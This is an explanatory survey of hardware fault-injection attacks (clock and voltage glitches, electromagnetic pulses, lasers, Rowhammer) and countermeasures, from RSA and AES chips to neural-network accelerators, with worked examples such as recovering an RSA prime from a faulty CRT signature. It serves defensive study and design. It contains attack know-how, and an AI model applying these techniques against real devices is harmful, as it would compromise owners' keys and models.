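# Countermeasures against fault-injection attacks: from cryptographic chips to neural-network accelerators

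## How faults are injected, and what a defence can do about them

In a fault-injection attack, someone deliberately causes an error in a chip in the hope of gaining from it. Such errors also happen by accident. The oldest research on accidental errors, from 1975, dealt with cosmic rays disrupting circuits in satellites, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field by Liu, Wang and colleagues. An attacker causes much the same kind of error but chooses where and when it happens. Cryptographers took up the subject in the late 1990s, after discovering that a faulty RSA signature can reveal the private key, and makers of smart cards and other security chips have been adding defences ever since.

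Neural networks are a newer target than cryptographic chips. The hardware runs a neural network as a long list of multiplications and additions. Most of the multiplications use a weight, a stored number that the network learned in training and that the chip reads at every use. Accelerators are chips that do this arithmetic in bulk, and the most common are graphics processors (GPUs). They process millions or billions of weights, and changing a few well-chosen ones can make a network useless or steer its answers. Whether the defences from cryptographic chips help here depends on what an attacker can physically do to the hardware and on what needs protecting.

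### Making a chip err

A digital chip works in steps set by a clock. Between two ticks, signals run through a block of logic gates, and at the next tick small storage cells capture whatever has arrived. The result is right only if the signals have settled by then. A clock glitch inserts a tick too early, so the cells capture an unfinished result. A voltage glitch briefly lowers the supply voltage, which slows the gates, so the signals may not have settled even for a tick that arrives on time. Liu and colleagues treat the two as one method because they produced identical faults in experiments. Either can make a processor skip an instruction or fetch wrong data.

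The other methods work more locally. For an electromagnetic pulse, the attacker holds a small coil just above the package and applies a short burst of high voltage to it, which induces currents in the chip's wiring. A laser switches transistors directly by freeing charge in the silicon. Rowhammer needs no equipment. A computer's main memory, DRAM, holds each bit as a small electric charge, and a program that reads one row of memory very often makes the rows beside it leak charge faster than the regular refresh restores it.

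| Method | Finest target | Equipment cost (Liu and colleagues) | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock or voltage glitch | An instant in time, usually across the whole chip | $50 to $600 | Wires to the clock or supply, sometimes software alone |
| Electromagnetic pulse | A small region of the chip | $4,000 to over $10,000 | Coil close to the chip, package closed |
| Laser | A single bit | $500 to over $50,000 | Chip in hand, package opened |
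| Rowhammer | Vulnerable bits in neighbouring memory rows | None | Ability to run code on the machine |

These prices are approximate, and the cheapest equipment keeps getting cheaper. *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks, Really?* (Breier and Hou, 2022) cites a $30 hobby board used in voltage attacks on the protected enclaves of both Intel and AMD processors, and home-built pulse generators that cost a few hundred dollars. Clock glitching works only on chips that take their clock signal from outside, as many smart cards do, however much the attacker spends. Laser attacks require skill as well as money, since removing the package can destroy the chip. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026), a security evaluation of a memory-protection scheme for processors, lists rarer methods that range from non-invasive heating and cooling to invasive focused ion beams.

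Sources differ on how precisely an attacker can aim an electromagnetic pulse. *Hardware Designer's Guide to Fault Attacks*, by Karaklajić, Schmidt and Verbauwhede, cites a pulse that caused a single-bit fault, while Liu and colleagues hold that the method cannot target a single bit. Both may be right, since a pulse can flip a single bit that the attacker did not choose.

Attackers do not always need physical access to inject faults. Phones and servers let software adjust voltage and clock frequency to save energy, and researchers have written programs that cause faults by pushing these settings past the safe range. In the cloud, several customers may share one FPGA, a reconfigurable chip. Tajik and Ganji (2020), in *Artificial Neural Networks and Fault Injection Attacks*, describe how one customer can load a circuit that wastes enough power to lower the shared supply voltage and disrupt another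 customer's neural network.

Most attempts fail, but an attacker can keep trying. Liu and colleagues quote success rates of about 1.4% for glitching and 2% for electromagnetic pulses, each from a particular experiment, though they argue that average time to success is the better measure. At a 1% success rate and ten tries a minute, an attacker succeeds in about ten minutes on average. A defence that cuts the rate a hundredfold raises that average to about 17 hours, and only a limit on the number of tries would stop the attack.

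### Fault models

Judging a defence requires a fault model, which is a set of assumptions about what the attacker can do. Karaklajić and colleagues build it from five properties: how precisely the attacker controls the fault's location, how precisely they control its timing, how many bits change, how those bits change, and how long the change lasts. Control over location ranges from hitting one chosen bit of one variable to hitting a variable the attacker cannot choose. The fault may flip a bit, force it to 1 or to 0, or change a whole byte to a random value.

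A countermeasure that works within its fault model, the set of faults an attacker is assumed to be able to cause, may fail outside it. For example, duplicating a circuit and comparing the two results catches any fault that affects only one copy. Breier and Hou report an attack that used two lasers to put the same fault into both copies, so the results matched and the comparison did not detect the fault. A fault model can also be too broad to be useful. Liu and colleagues found that software tools that let almost any bit or instruction fail mark nearly every line of a program as vulnerable, which is of little help to a programmer.

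A fault's duration matters more for neural networks than for most cryptography. A transient fault affects one computation, and the next one is correct. A persistent fault stays in storage until something rewrites the data (Karaklajić and colleagues call this "permanent" and keep a separate class for physical damage). The same disturbance can cause either kind, depending on where it lands. In a register, which a processor overwrites constantly, the error disappears almost at once. In working memory it lasts longer, and in flash storage it survives a restart.

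### The path of a weight

Weights are stored in a file on a disk or in flash storage. When the network starts, the host computer copies the file into the accelerator's external memory, usually DRAM on separate chips, because there are too many weights to fit on the accelerator. A bus then carries them, block by block, into an on-chip buffer made of SRAM, a faster kind of memory. The buffer feeds an array of multipliers. Each multiplies a weight by an input value, adders sum the products, and a simple function (the activation) turns the sum into an input for the next layer. The last layer's output is the result.

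Attackers can inject faults at every stage, but the methods differ. In *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025) sort the risks by whether the attacker can reach the chip or only what surrounds it. External memory is vulnerable to Rowhammer, pulses and lasers, and an attacker who probes the bus can alter data in transit. Some recent accelerators stack their memory inside the processor's package, and some security designs then treat that memory as trusted. Stacking removes the exposed bus but does not address leakage between neighbouring rows. On the chip, pulses and lasers can flip bits in buffers, while clock or power-supply glitches mostly affect the multipliers and adders, whose results then arrive late.

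An error in the model file corrupts every later run until someone replaces the file. An error in DRAM lasts until the next reload, and an error in the buffer lasts until the next block arrives. A single multiplier error corrupts one product.

Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, demonstrate this on a commercial product, a small accelerator that plugs into a USB port. They loaded three image classifiers in turn and fired single electromagnetic pulses at the chip. Some pulses had no effect, some slightly reduced accuracy, and some hung the device. In 18 to 31% of trials at the sensitive spots, accuracy fell below 5% and stayed there across runs until the experimenters reloaded the network. The device kept returning answers and raised no error. Pulses had the same effect when the network was loaded but idle, so weights that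 passed a check at loading time could still be corrupted afterwards. The stick offers no way to read back its internal state, so exactly what the pulses corrupted is unknown. The persistent damage could be in the weights or in something that controls how they are used.

Faults can also hit two targets outside the data path, the control logic and the configuration fuses. Control logic decides which data go where and which operation comes next. If a fault changes an address, intact weights go to the wrong multipliers, and checking the stored weights will not reveal the fault. Configuration fuses are bits that the manufacturer or owner writes once and that the chip reads when it starts. They determine, for example, whether the chip accepts only signed software and whether its debugging port is open.

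Raspberry Pi offered a prize for extracting a secret from its RP2350 microcontroller. Its *Security through transparency* describes how one winner, Aedan Cullen, got in through the fuses that store the chip's settings. As a defence, the chip read a word of known value alongside each sensitive setting, on the assumption that a power fault would garble that word too. But when the supply dropped just after such a read, the fuse memory repeated the last word it had delivered. The chip then read the known word as its settings, which opened the debugging port. The designers' fault model covered garbled words but not a valid word in the wrong place. In *Security through Transparency*, Muench, Cullen and colleagues present five attacks on the same chip, by voltage, electromagnetic pulse and laser, all of which worked despite its dedicated countermeasures.

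### What one flipped bit does to a number

Many accelerators store weights as small integers, which saves memory and energy. The value of such a quantized weight is its stored integer times a scale factor (some schemes also add an offset). In the usual 8-bit encoding, two's complement, the lower seven bits are worth 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and the top bit, called the sign bit, is worth −128, so the integer 5 is stored as 00000101.

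- If bit 0 flips, the pattern is 00000100, which is 4.
- If bit 6 flips, it is 01000101, which is 69.
- If the sign bit flips, it is 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123.

With a scale factor of 0.01, a single bit flip can change an 8-bit weight of 0.05 to 0.04, 0.69 or −1.23. The last error is bad but bounded, because one flip moves an 8-bit integer by at most 128 steps, and no number of flips takes it outside the range −128 to 127.

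Floating-point numbers have no such ceiling within reach. The 16-bit format has one sign bit *s*, five exponent bits that encode a number *e*, and ten fraction bits *m*, and for ordinary numbers the value is

(−1)^*s* × 2^(*e* − 15) × 1.*m*

For 0.5, the exponent field is 01110, or 14, and the fraction is zero, which gives 2^−1. Flipping the top exponent bit changes the field to 11110, or 30, and the value to 2^15 = 32,768, which is 65,536 times the original weight. Flipping the lowest fraction bit instead would change the weight to about 0.5005. The effect is worse for weights between 1 and 2. Their exponent field is 01111, and flipping its top bit gives 11111, which the format reserves for infinity and "not a number", a marker that makes any sum containing it "not a number" as well.

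Measurements by Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) in *The Weight of a Bit* support the arithmetic. They stored four image classifiers on a memory chip in four number formats and injected faults with electromagnetic pulses. After a single injection, the floating-point versions lost almost all their accuracy. The integer versions generally kept much more, and the best of them, a large network with 8-bit weights, still classified about 70% of images correctly. The density of faults was broadly similar in all formats, so the difference came from what the damaged bits represented in each format. The experimenters paid special attention to damaged bytes with the values 254 and 255, which are nearly harmless as 8-bit two's-complement integers (−2 and −1) but produce "not a number" as the upper half of a 16-bit floating-point number.

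However, integer networks withstood pulses well partly because a pulse scatters its damage. An attacker who can choose which bits to flip needs only 10 to 20 flips to reduce an integer network's accuracy to chance, according to work that Lee and colleagues survey.

### Four kinds of defence

The first kind of defence prevents the fault. A metal layer over the chip blocks a laser from the front, a clock generator inside the chip leaves no clock line to tamper with, and extra refreshes restore the charge in threatened memory rows. The drawback, according to Karaklajić and colleagues, is that each measure stops one way of injecting faults, and people keep inventing others.

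Detection methods let faults happen and check for their consequences. This requires redundancy, meaning extra hardware, time or data that supplies a second version to compare with. Doing everything twice adds at least 100% overhead in area or time, while storing short check values with the data adds less. Sensors for light, voltage or electromagnetic fields are also a form of detection, but they monitor the physical disturbance instead of the data. Detection has two weak points. A fault can skip the comparison, and the device needs a sensible response to an alarm. A smart card can withhold its answer, but whether the fault mattered can still reveal part of a key, which cryptographers call a safe-error attack.

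Correction goes further than detection by restoring the right value, using a majority vote among three copies, an error-correcting code, or a fresh fetch of the data from a clean source. It usually takes more redundancy than detection. Lee and colleagues note that real-time applications may have no alternative to correction, because halting an accelerator that steers a car is also a failure.

A designer can also let a fault through but make it harmless. For a cipher, this means that the faulty output carries no information about the key. For a network, it means that no likely fault changes the result much, and using integers instead of floating-point numbers already helps a little. Karaklajić and colleagues judge that, in cryptography, such inherent protection adds the least overhead, often none, but is also the narrowest, so they would always combine it with detection. They aim to make attacks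 too expensive, since they do not expect any combination of countermeasures to make them impossible.

### Keys and weights

All four kinds were originally developed to protect a cryptographic key, a short secret that is typically 128 or 256 bits long. Everything else about the device may be public. Because leaking the key even once breaks the device's security, the defender worries mainly about what a faulty output reveals, and suppressing that output works well.

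Weights differ from keys in size and often in secrecy. A network with eight billion 8-bit weights has 64 billion bits to protect, 250 million times as many as a 256-bit key. Often anyone can download the weights. Where they are a trade secret, faults may help a thief extract them, and Tajik and Ganji point out that the thief does not need exact values, since approximate weights can give the same answers. If the network is published, withholding its output protects no secret and leaves the user without an answer. The owner needs the weights to stay unchanged.

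A neural network's size helps the defender in one way. A single wrong bit in a cryptographic key ruins every operation that uses the key, but a network tolerates a good deal of small random noise, so an attacker has to work out which bits matter. Lee and colleagues observe that the methods for finding those bits generally require full knowledge of the network, which an attacker has if the network has been published.

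An accelerator that only runs a network never updates the weights, so an unnoticed persistent fault affects every later request, while a network still in training can often recover as it learns. Because the weights don't change, their correct values are known in advance, and the defender can prepare a check once, before the network goes into service. A cipher's output is new each time, so checking it requires some form of recomputation. For a network, most of the overhead comes from repeating the check often enough, on billions of weights that the chip is already reading as fast as its memory allows.

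## Repeating and checking the computation, 1996 to 2011

In the first defences against fault attacks, a device computed its answer, tested it or computed it again, and released it only if the check succeeded. These checks were needed because a single wrong digital signature can reveal the key used to make it, as Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton announced in 1996 and explained in full in *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations* (2001).

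### One wrong signature

Their main example is RSA, a signature scheme whose security relies on the difficulty of factoring. The owner picks two large primes, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product *N* together with a number *e*. Anyone who can factor *N* into *p* and *q* can work out the owner's secret exponent *d* and forge signatures. To sign a message *x*, a number smaller than *N*, the owner computes *S* = *x*^*d* mod *N*, the remainder after dividing *x*^*d* by *N*. Anyone can then verify the signature by checking that *S*^*e* mod *N* equals *x*.

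Raising a number to the power *d* is slow, so most devices compute *x*^*d* mod *p* and *x*^*d* mod *q* separately. They combine the results using the Chinese remainder theorem (CRT), which recovers a number below *N* from its remainders modulo *p* and *q*. The numbers and exponents are half as long, so each computation takes an eighth of the time and the whole signature takes a quarter. But a fault can corrupt one result and leave the other correct.

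A small example shows why that breaks the security of the scheme. Let *p* = 11 and *q* = 13, so *N* = 143, and let *e* = 7, which gives *d* = 103. The message is 5. The two halves of the signature are 5^103 mod 11 = 4 and 5^103 mod 13 = 8. The correct signature is 125, the only number below 143 with those two remainders, and it verifies because 125^7 mod 143 = 5.

Suppose a fault flips the lowest bit of the second half, so that 8 becomes 9. The device combines 4 and 9 and gets 48, which is still right modulo 11 but wrong modulo 13. Anyone who checks this signature finds that 48^7 mod 143 is 126 instead of 5. The difference, 5 − 126 = −121, is a multiple of 11, because that half was correct, but not of 13. The greatest common divisor therefore picks out one of the secret primes:

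gcd(5 − 48^7, 143) = 11

Dividing 143 by 11 gives the other prime factor, 13. The same formula, gcd(*x* − *Ŝ*^*e*, *N*) for a message *x* and its faulty signature *Ŝ*, works for primes hundreds of digits long, because a greatest common divisor is easy to compute even when *N* is hard to factor. Boneh and colleagues originally used a correct and a faulty signature of the same message (here 125 − 48 = 77, which also shares the factor 11 with 143). Arjen Lenstra then noticed that the message can replace the correct signature.

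The attack works with any fault that affects only one of the two halves, no matter how many bits it changes or how. The fault can even be accidental. Boneh and colleagues describe a certificate authority, an organisation that signs other people's credentials, whose computer makes one rare error. Whoever receives the invalid certificate could then try to extract the authority's key. RSA without the CRT shortcut is much harder to attack. Their method needs about 1,000 faulty signatures for a 1024-bit *N*, and each fault must flip a single bit of an intermediate value. These attacks were theoretical at first, and Boneh and colleagues knew of no published experiment that had tried them on real hardware.

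### Checking before release

The simplest remedy is for the device to verify its own signature before releasing it. In the toy case, it computes 48^7 mod 143, gets 126 instead of 5, and withholds the result, so the attacker never gets the faulty signature, 48, that the formula requires. This check is unusually good because each message has exactly one valid RSA signature, so no wrong value can pass unless the attacker also disturbs the check itself.

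Verification time depends on *e*. It takes two multiplications if *e* is 3, but much longer if *e* is large. Verification is also slow for some other signature schemes, such as the US standard DSS. Adi Shamir proposed a faster check for RSA with CRT. The device picks a small random number *r*, computes one half modulo *p* × *r* and the other modulo *q* × *r*, and compares the two results modulo *r*. Both should equal *x*^*d* mod *r*.

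With *r* = 7 in the toy case, the halves become 5^103 mod 77 = 26 and 5^103 mod 91 = 47. Both leave the remainder 5 when divided by 7, so the device reduces them to the usual 4 and 8 and combines those into 125. If a fault had changed 47 to 46, the remainders would have been 5 and 4, and the device would have stopped. A fault that changed 47 to 54 would have gone undetected, since 54 also leaves 5. A random error goes undetected about once in *r* times, which is far too often for *r* = 7 but only about once in four billion times for a 32-bit *r*.

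The extra modulus covers the two long exponentiations, which take most of the time, but not the step that combines them. If a fault turns 8 into 9 after the comparison, the device outputs 48 as before. Boneh and colleagues therefore want other protection for the CRT step, and still prefer plain verification when *e* is small. They also note that some signature formats mix a random string into the message before signing. The recipient of a faulty signature does not know that string, and so lacks the value of *x* that the formula needs.

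### Differential fault analysis

*Differential Fault Analysis of Secret Key Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1997) extended fault attacks to block ciphers, which encrypt data in fixed-size blocks and have no secret primes for a fault to expose. AES, the standard block cipher, takes a 16-byte block through ten rounds of substitution and mixing (for a 128-bit key) and adds a different round key, derived from the main key, in each. The attacker encrypts the same data twice, once normally and once with a fault near the end, and compares the outputs. For each possible value of a byte of the last round key, the attacker works backwards from both outputs and checks whether the assumed fault, such as one flipped bit, could have caused the difference between them. Most wrong guesses imply an impossible difference, and a few more faulty outputs eliminate the rest. According to *Design and characterisation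 of an AES chip embedding countermeasures* (Agoyan, Bouquet and colleagues, 2011), three outputs with a one-bit fault just before the last round identify a key byte with 99% probability. A fault one round earlier spreads to four bytes, and two such outputs reveal all four corresponding key bytes with 97% probability. Once the whole last round key is known, the attacker can compute the main key from it.

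### The price of doing it again

A block cipher has no public key to verify its output with, so the device has to check the computation against a second one. It can run the same circuit twice in a row or run two copies side by side. It can also decrypt the output and compare the result with the original input. To correct errors as well as detect them, it needs at least three versions of the computation and a majority vote.

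By 2006, researchers had proposed several rival countermeasures, and claimed that most of them could detect faults with much less overhead than a second computation. In *A Comparative Cost/Security Analysis of Fault Attack Countermeasures*, Malkin, Standaert and Yung (2006) compared them on the same terms, using AES as the running example. The first three rows below follow their analysis. The figures for three circuits come from simple multiplication.

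| Method | Extra area | Throughput | Faults covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same circuit, run twice | Close to none | Halved | Detects those that affect only one of the runs |
| Two circuits side by side | About 100% | Unchanged | Detects those in one circuit, including lasting ones |
| Decrypt and compare | Little if the device already has an idle decryption circuit, otherwise up to about 100% | Halved if both directions share one circuit, otherwise unchanged | Detects brief faults, and lasting ones if the two directions use separate circuits |
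| Three circuits and a vote | About 200%, plus the voter | Unchanged | Corrects those in one circuit |

All four also need comparators, and a designer has to decide how often to compare. Checking a 128-bit block once, at the end, takes 128 one-bit comparators, while checking it after each of ten rounds takes 1,280 if every round has its own circuit. Karaklajić and colleagues explain that early checks are useful because some attackers measure the chip's power consumption or radiation while it is still working on the faulty data. These attackers already have the measurements they need by the time a final check stops the output.

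Running the same circuit twice does not detect a lasting defect, because a stuck wire spoils both runs in the same way. Decrypting the result can expose such a defect, since it sends different data through the hardware. This check particularly suits involutional ciphers, in which the same operation both encrypts and decrypts. The inventors of one such scheme put its time overhead at close to 0%. Malkin and colleagues disagreed, because the circuit spends every second clock cycle checking and so processes half as much data as it could. The low figure is realistic only when each block depends on the encrypted result of the one before, since the circuit would then have idle cycles anyway.

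Schemes that replaced the second computation with a few check bits fared worse in the comparison. The smallest added a single parity bit, which records whether the number of 1s is even or odd, and took 7.4% more area. It misses every fault that flips two bits. Its designers had argued that about 85% of errors in logic circuits affect only one bit, but that figure describes accidents, not attacks. Even an 85% detection rate would be too low, because two faulty outputs can be enough to break AES, and an attacker would collect two undetected ones after about 13 attempts. The only scheme that dealt well with faults of every size took 77% more area and ran more slowly, which reduced throughput per unit area by 51%, almost exactly as much as plain duplication does.

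These percentages are not strictly comparable, as Malkin and colleagues admit, because the schemes started from AES circuits of different sizes, and the same addition is a larger percentage of a smaller circuit. Their conclusion does not depend on the exact figures, though. Most of the schemes with low overhead achieved it by assuming a weak attacker, and protecting against a realistic one raised the overhead to about that of doing the whole computation twice.

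### The same fault in both copies

Duplication did well in that comparison partly because Malkin and colleagues assumed that when a device compares *n* bits, a fault goes unnoticed with probability 2^−*n*. For a 128-bit block, that is less than one in 10^38. This holds if errors in the two copies are random and independent, but an attacker may be able to cause the same error in both.

Agoyan and colleagues built a chip that duplicated the AES rounds and the circuit that derives the round keys. They cited the comparison by Malkin and colleagues as their reason for choosing duplication, which took 67% more area than an unprotected version. The second copy worked on complemented data, with a 0 wherever the first had a 1. This was meant to even out the power consumption so that an attacker could not read the key from it. After every round, the chip compared the copies and scrambled the output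 if they differed.

The design detected every fault caused by more than 5,000 laser injections near the end of the encryption. A laser acts on a small spot, and the cells of the two copies were scattered over the chip. Roscian, Praden and colleagues later tested the same chip in *Security characterisation of a hardened AES cryptosystem using a laser* (2012) and also judged it very hard to put the same fault into both copies with a single beam.

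The researchers then shortened a single clock cycle, which affects the whole chip at once. They made 60,000 tries on the ninth round over 36 hours. In 235 of them, the output had exactly one wrong byte, meaning that both copies had matching errors and the comparison had passed. Another 20,000 tries, on the eighth round, took 13 hours and produced nine undetected faults, six of them usable. The comparison therefore failed in about four of every 1,000 tries on the ninth round and four of every 10,000 on the eighth. Together the two experiments revealed 13 of the 16 bytes of the last round key and narrowed a fourteenth to three candidates. That left fewer than 200,000 combinations, which a computer can try almost instantly.

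To find out why, they measured how long the signals in each copy took to settle. The times varied with the data, but both copies fell in the same range, about 11.5 to 13.1 billionths of a second. A clock tick within that range could arrive before either copy had finished, sometimes with the same bit unsettled in both. If one copy had been clearly slower, an early tick would have disrupted it first, and the comparison would have detected the fault. But they believed the similar timing also kept the power consumption balanced, so separating the copies in time would probably have let an attacker read the key from the power supply instead. Dutertre, Fournier and colleagues (2011), who included several of the same researchers, concluded more generally in *Review of fault injection mechanisms and consequences on countermeasures design* that even hardware duplication, which designers usually regarded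 as secure, had failed against cheap equipment.

A common-mode fault produces the same error in every copy of a computation, through either one cause or two well-matched ones. Selmke, Heyszl and Sigl (2016), in *Attack on DFA protected AES by Simultaneous Laser Fault Injections*, used two lasers to do this, aiming them at corresponding storage cells in a duplicated AES circuit. Of 80,000 shots, 21,845 caused faults that an attacker could not use and 229 (0.29%) caused usable ones. One usable fault was enough, and getting it took about five minutes. Finding the right cells was harder. The researchers had mapped them beforehand with test circuits on the same reconfigurable chip, which an attacker cannot do on a finished product, but they thought reverse engineering and trial and error could replace the map.

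Running one circuit twice is no safer, because the same data pass through the same gates both times. The same gates are therefore the last to settle, and a glitch at the same point in each run tends to produce the same error. Matching errors are worse in a vote among three copies, because two of them outvote the correct value and the device then releases the wrong answer as a corrected result.

The remedies make the copies less alike. Selmke and colleagues suggest storing one copy's data in a transformed form, so that flipping the same cell in both copies no longer causes the same error. They also suggest varying the timing between the copies and scattering their storage cells, though these measures would only make the attack more laborious. Decrypting the output and comparing it with the original input also benefits from this difference, because decryption is a different computation from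 encryption.

### What a withheld answer reveals

Even a perfect comparison would not stop a safe-error attack. *Checking before output may not be enough against fault-based cryptanalysis* (Yen and Joye, 2000) described one in which the attacker doesn't need to see a wrong output and only has to know whether the device answered correctly after a fault.

The usual example comes from a defence against power analysis. To compute 5^103 mod 143 directly, without the CRT, a device goes through the binary digits of 103, 1100111. At each digit it squares the running result, and if the digit is 1 it also multiplies by 5. The extra multiplications are visible in the device's power consumption and reveal the exponent, which is the key. Designers therefore made the device multiply at every digit and discard the product when the digit is 0.

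If an attacker disturbs the multiplication at the third digit, which is 0, the device discards the wrong product, so it still arrives at 125, verifies it and releases it. If the attacker disturbs the multiplication at the second digit, which is 1, the result is wrong and the device withholds it. Each fault therefore reveals one digit of the key, and checking the output more thoroughly does not help. This is called a safe-error attack because the error is harmless for one value of the digit. A related version disturbs a memory cell that the device may or may not overwrite, depending on the key.

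Karaklajić and colleagues know of no general protection against this attack. Redundant computation does not stop it, and they recommend an algorithm in which every operation affects the result, so that an attacker has no harmless place to put a fault. A majority vote could in principle hide whether a fault had an effect by always restoring the correct answer, but only if the fault stays within one copy and the repair has no visible side effects. With this attack in mind, Agoyan and colleagues made their chip scramble faulty outputs. They rejected returning a fixed value because the attacker would have learned from it that the fault had an effect. Researchers later extended the attack to ciphers without dummy operations, where a fault can have no effect because the bit already had the value the fault would set.

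### Two runs on the same wrong weights

Safe-error attacks are not much of a concern for a neural network whose weights are public. Whether the other methods in this family still work depends on where the fault occurs. If it corrupts one product in a multiplier, a second run gives a different result and the comparison detects the error, as it would for a cipher. Designers can reduce the extra computation by repeating only a few of the network's layers.

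The inverse checks are harder to apply to neural networks. The activation functions between layers usually discard information (a common one replaces every negative sum with zero), so the input cannot be recovered by running the network backwards from its answer. Unlike an RSA signature, the answer also does not have to satisfy a simple public equation.

The larger problem is that every method based on repetition depends on correct input. Boneh and colleagues found this problem in identification protocols, in which a device proves its identity by answering a challenge. Their attack flipped a bit of a stored random number while the device was waiting for the challenge. The device then calculated its response correctly, but from the wrong number. They concluded that checking the computation could not help and that devices had to store error-detection bits with the data in memory. Karaklajić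 and colleagues make the same point about any stored parameter and recommend a separate check each time the device reads one.

A weight is a stored parameter too. If the input is 2, the 8-bit weight of 0.05 should give a product of 0.10. When a flipped sign bit changes the weight to −1.23, the first run computes −2.46 instead. A second run gives the same wrong result, whether it uses the same multiplier or a separate one, and so would a third run added for a majority vote. Repetition therefore catches only transient faults and misses persistent ones.

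If the second run used its own copy of the weights, comparing the two runs could again reveal a corrupted weight. Storing a second copy is easy for a cipher, whose 128-bit key occupies 16 bytes. A network with eight billion 8-bit weights occupies 8 gigabytes, so two copies take 16 gigabytes. Deciding which of two differing weights is right requires a third copy, for a total of 24 gigabytes. The accelerator would also have to fetch every weight twice for each comparison, which roughly halves the network's speed when memory speed is already the limit. An attacker who can choose which bits to flip might still make the same change in both copies.

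## Error-detecting codes, from parity to codes built for attackers, 2002 onward

An error-detecting code can reveal that a stored weight has changed, and it takes much less memory than a full second copy of the weights. The device computes a few extra bits from the data and stores them alongside it. Engineers first developed such codes for accidental errors on noisy lines and in memory. In the early 2000s, designers of cipher circuits began using them against fault attacks, where the errors may come from someone who knows the code.

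### Codewords, distance and parity

A code adds *r* check bits to *k* data bits according to a fixed rule, and together they form a codeword. Each set of data bits has only one correct set of check bits, so one in 2^*r* of all words of *k* + *r* bits is a codeword. When the device reads the data, it recomputes the check bits and raises an alarm if they differ from the stored ones. A completely random word therefore passes with probability 2^−*r* (Medwed, 2010, *Protecting Security-Aware Devices Against Implementation Attacks*).

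The simplest code adds a single parity bit, set here to make the total number of 1s even. The 8-bit weight 5, or 00000101, contains two 1s, so its parity bit is 0. If the sign bit flips, the weight becomes −123 and has three 1s, which triggers an alarm. If the lowest bit flips as well, the weight becomes −124, or 10000100, which has two 1s again and passes the check. Every flip switches the count between even and odd, so parity catches any odd number of flips and misses any even number.

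The distance between two words is the number of positions in which they differ, and the distance of a code is the smallest distance between any two of its codewords. A code with distance *D* detects every error of fewer than *D* flips, because so few flips cannot turn one codeword into another. Parity has a distance of 2. Plain duplication also has a distance of only 2, since flipping the same bit in both copies produces a valid pair. The attackers with two lasers did this deliberately. By Medwed's formula, two random flips across a 16-bit word and its copy go undetected about 3% of the time.

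### Parity through a cipher

Parity is easy to check in memory, which should return the same bits it received. A cipher changes its data, so the circuit has to predict the parity of the result. Karri, Kuznetsov and Goessel (2003), in *Parity-Based Concurrent Error Detection of Substitution-Permutation Network Block Ciphers*, showed how to do this for a small example cipher with 16-bit blocks and four rounds.

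Their circuit computes the parity of the input and updates that one bit at every step. Rearranging bits does not change the parity. Adding a round key changes it by the key's own parity, which the device can work out in advance. The substitution tables, or S-boxes, replace four bits with four others and change the parity for only some inputs, so the designers gave each table a fifth output that is 1 whenever the parity changes. For example, one table replaces 0101 with 1111, and the fifth output is 0 because both have an even number of 1s. It replaces 0000 with 1110, which has three 1s, so the fifth output is 1. After the last round, the circuit compares the predicted parity with the actual parity.

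Ciphers spread a single wrong bit over the whole block within a few rounds. Bertoni, Breveglieri and colleagues (2003), in *Error Analysis and Detection Procedures for a Hardware Implementation*, therefore expected one parity bit for a whole AES block to catch at best about half of all faults. Karri and colleagues showed that this spreading does not weaken detection in their design. The later S-boxes receive wrong data, but their fifth outputs give the parity change for that same data, so a mismatch from round one survives to the final comparison.

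In simulations of a single defect in an S-box, the check caught every error when each output had its own logic gates. When outputs shared gates, one defect could corrupt two of them, and detection fell to 96.3%. The fifth output made the S-boxes 18 to 24% larger.

Bertoni and colleagues instead gave each of the 16 bytes in an AES block its own parity bit, so that two flips cancel only if they hit the same byte. They simulated ten million encryptions for each number of flips from 2 to 16. The check caught every error with an odd number of flips and missed 0.875% of the double flips, mostly pairs within one byte. For larger even numbers of flips, the share missed fell to about 0.003%. The parity bits had to pass through the S-boxes, which doubled from 256 entries to 512. Half the entries hold deliberately wrong parity, so that an error in the input still shows in the output.

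Those percentages hold only if the flips are random. An attacker who aims at one byte, or whose laser spot covers two neighbouring cells in it, will produce undetected pairs of flips much more often. As a partial remedy, Medwed suggests interleaving, which places bits from different groups next to each other so that a fault in a few adjacent cells flips only one bit per group.

### Correcting one error and detecting two

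Parity shows that a bit is wrong but not which one. A code with more check bits can locate it. Medwed gives an example with four data bits, *d*1 to *d*4, and three check bits:

*c*1 = *d*1 ⊕ *d*3 ⊕ *d*4
*c*2 = *d*1 ⊕ *d*2 ⊕ *d*4
*c*3 = *d*1 ⊕ *d*2 ⊕ *d*3

Here ⊕ means exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. A 4-bit weight of 5 is 0101, its check bits are 101, and the codeword is 0101 101. To check the codeword, the decoder recomputes the check bits and XORs them with the stored ones to get the syndrome, which is 000 if the codeword is intact. If *d*1 flips, the syndrome is 111, because *d*1 appears in all three formulas. Flips in the other data bits give 011, 101 and 110, and flips in the check bits give 100, 010 and 001. All seven syndromes are different, so the syndrome identifies which bit to flip back.

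Two flips would mislead this decoder. If *d*1 and *d*2 both flip, the syndrome is 100, which points to *c*1, so the decoder flips *c*1 and adds a third error. An eighth bit, the parity of the other seven, lets the decoder distinguish one flip from two. When the overall parity is wrong, the decoder assumes a single flip and corrects it. When the parity is right but the syndrome is not 000, at least two bits have flipped, and the decoder raises an alarm without changing anything. This is a SECDED code (single error correction, double error detection), the kind that servers and many GPUs use for their memory.

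A SECDED code has a distance of 4, meaning that any two codewords differ in at least four bits. After one flip, the word differs from the correct codeword in one bit and from every other codeword in at least three, so the decoder can safely correct it. After two flips, it differs from the correct codeword in two bits and possibly from a wrong one in two as well, so the decoder cannot determine which is correct. After three flips, it may differ from a wrong codeword in only one bit, in which case the decoder changes it to that wrong codeword.

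This can happen to the weight 5, whose full codeword is 0101 101 0. If the first three bits flip, the word becomes 1011 101 0. The overall parity is wrong and the syndrome is 001, so the decoder flips *c*3, producing the valid codeword 1011 100 0. In 4-bit two's complement, 1011 is −5, so the weight has changed sign, but the device logs a successful correction.

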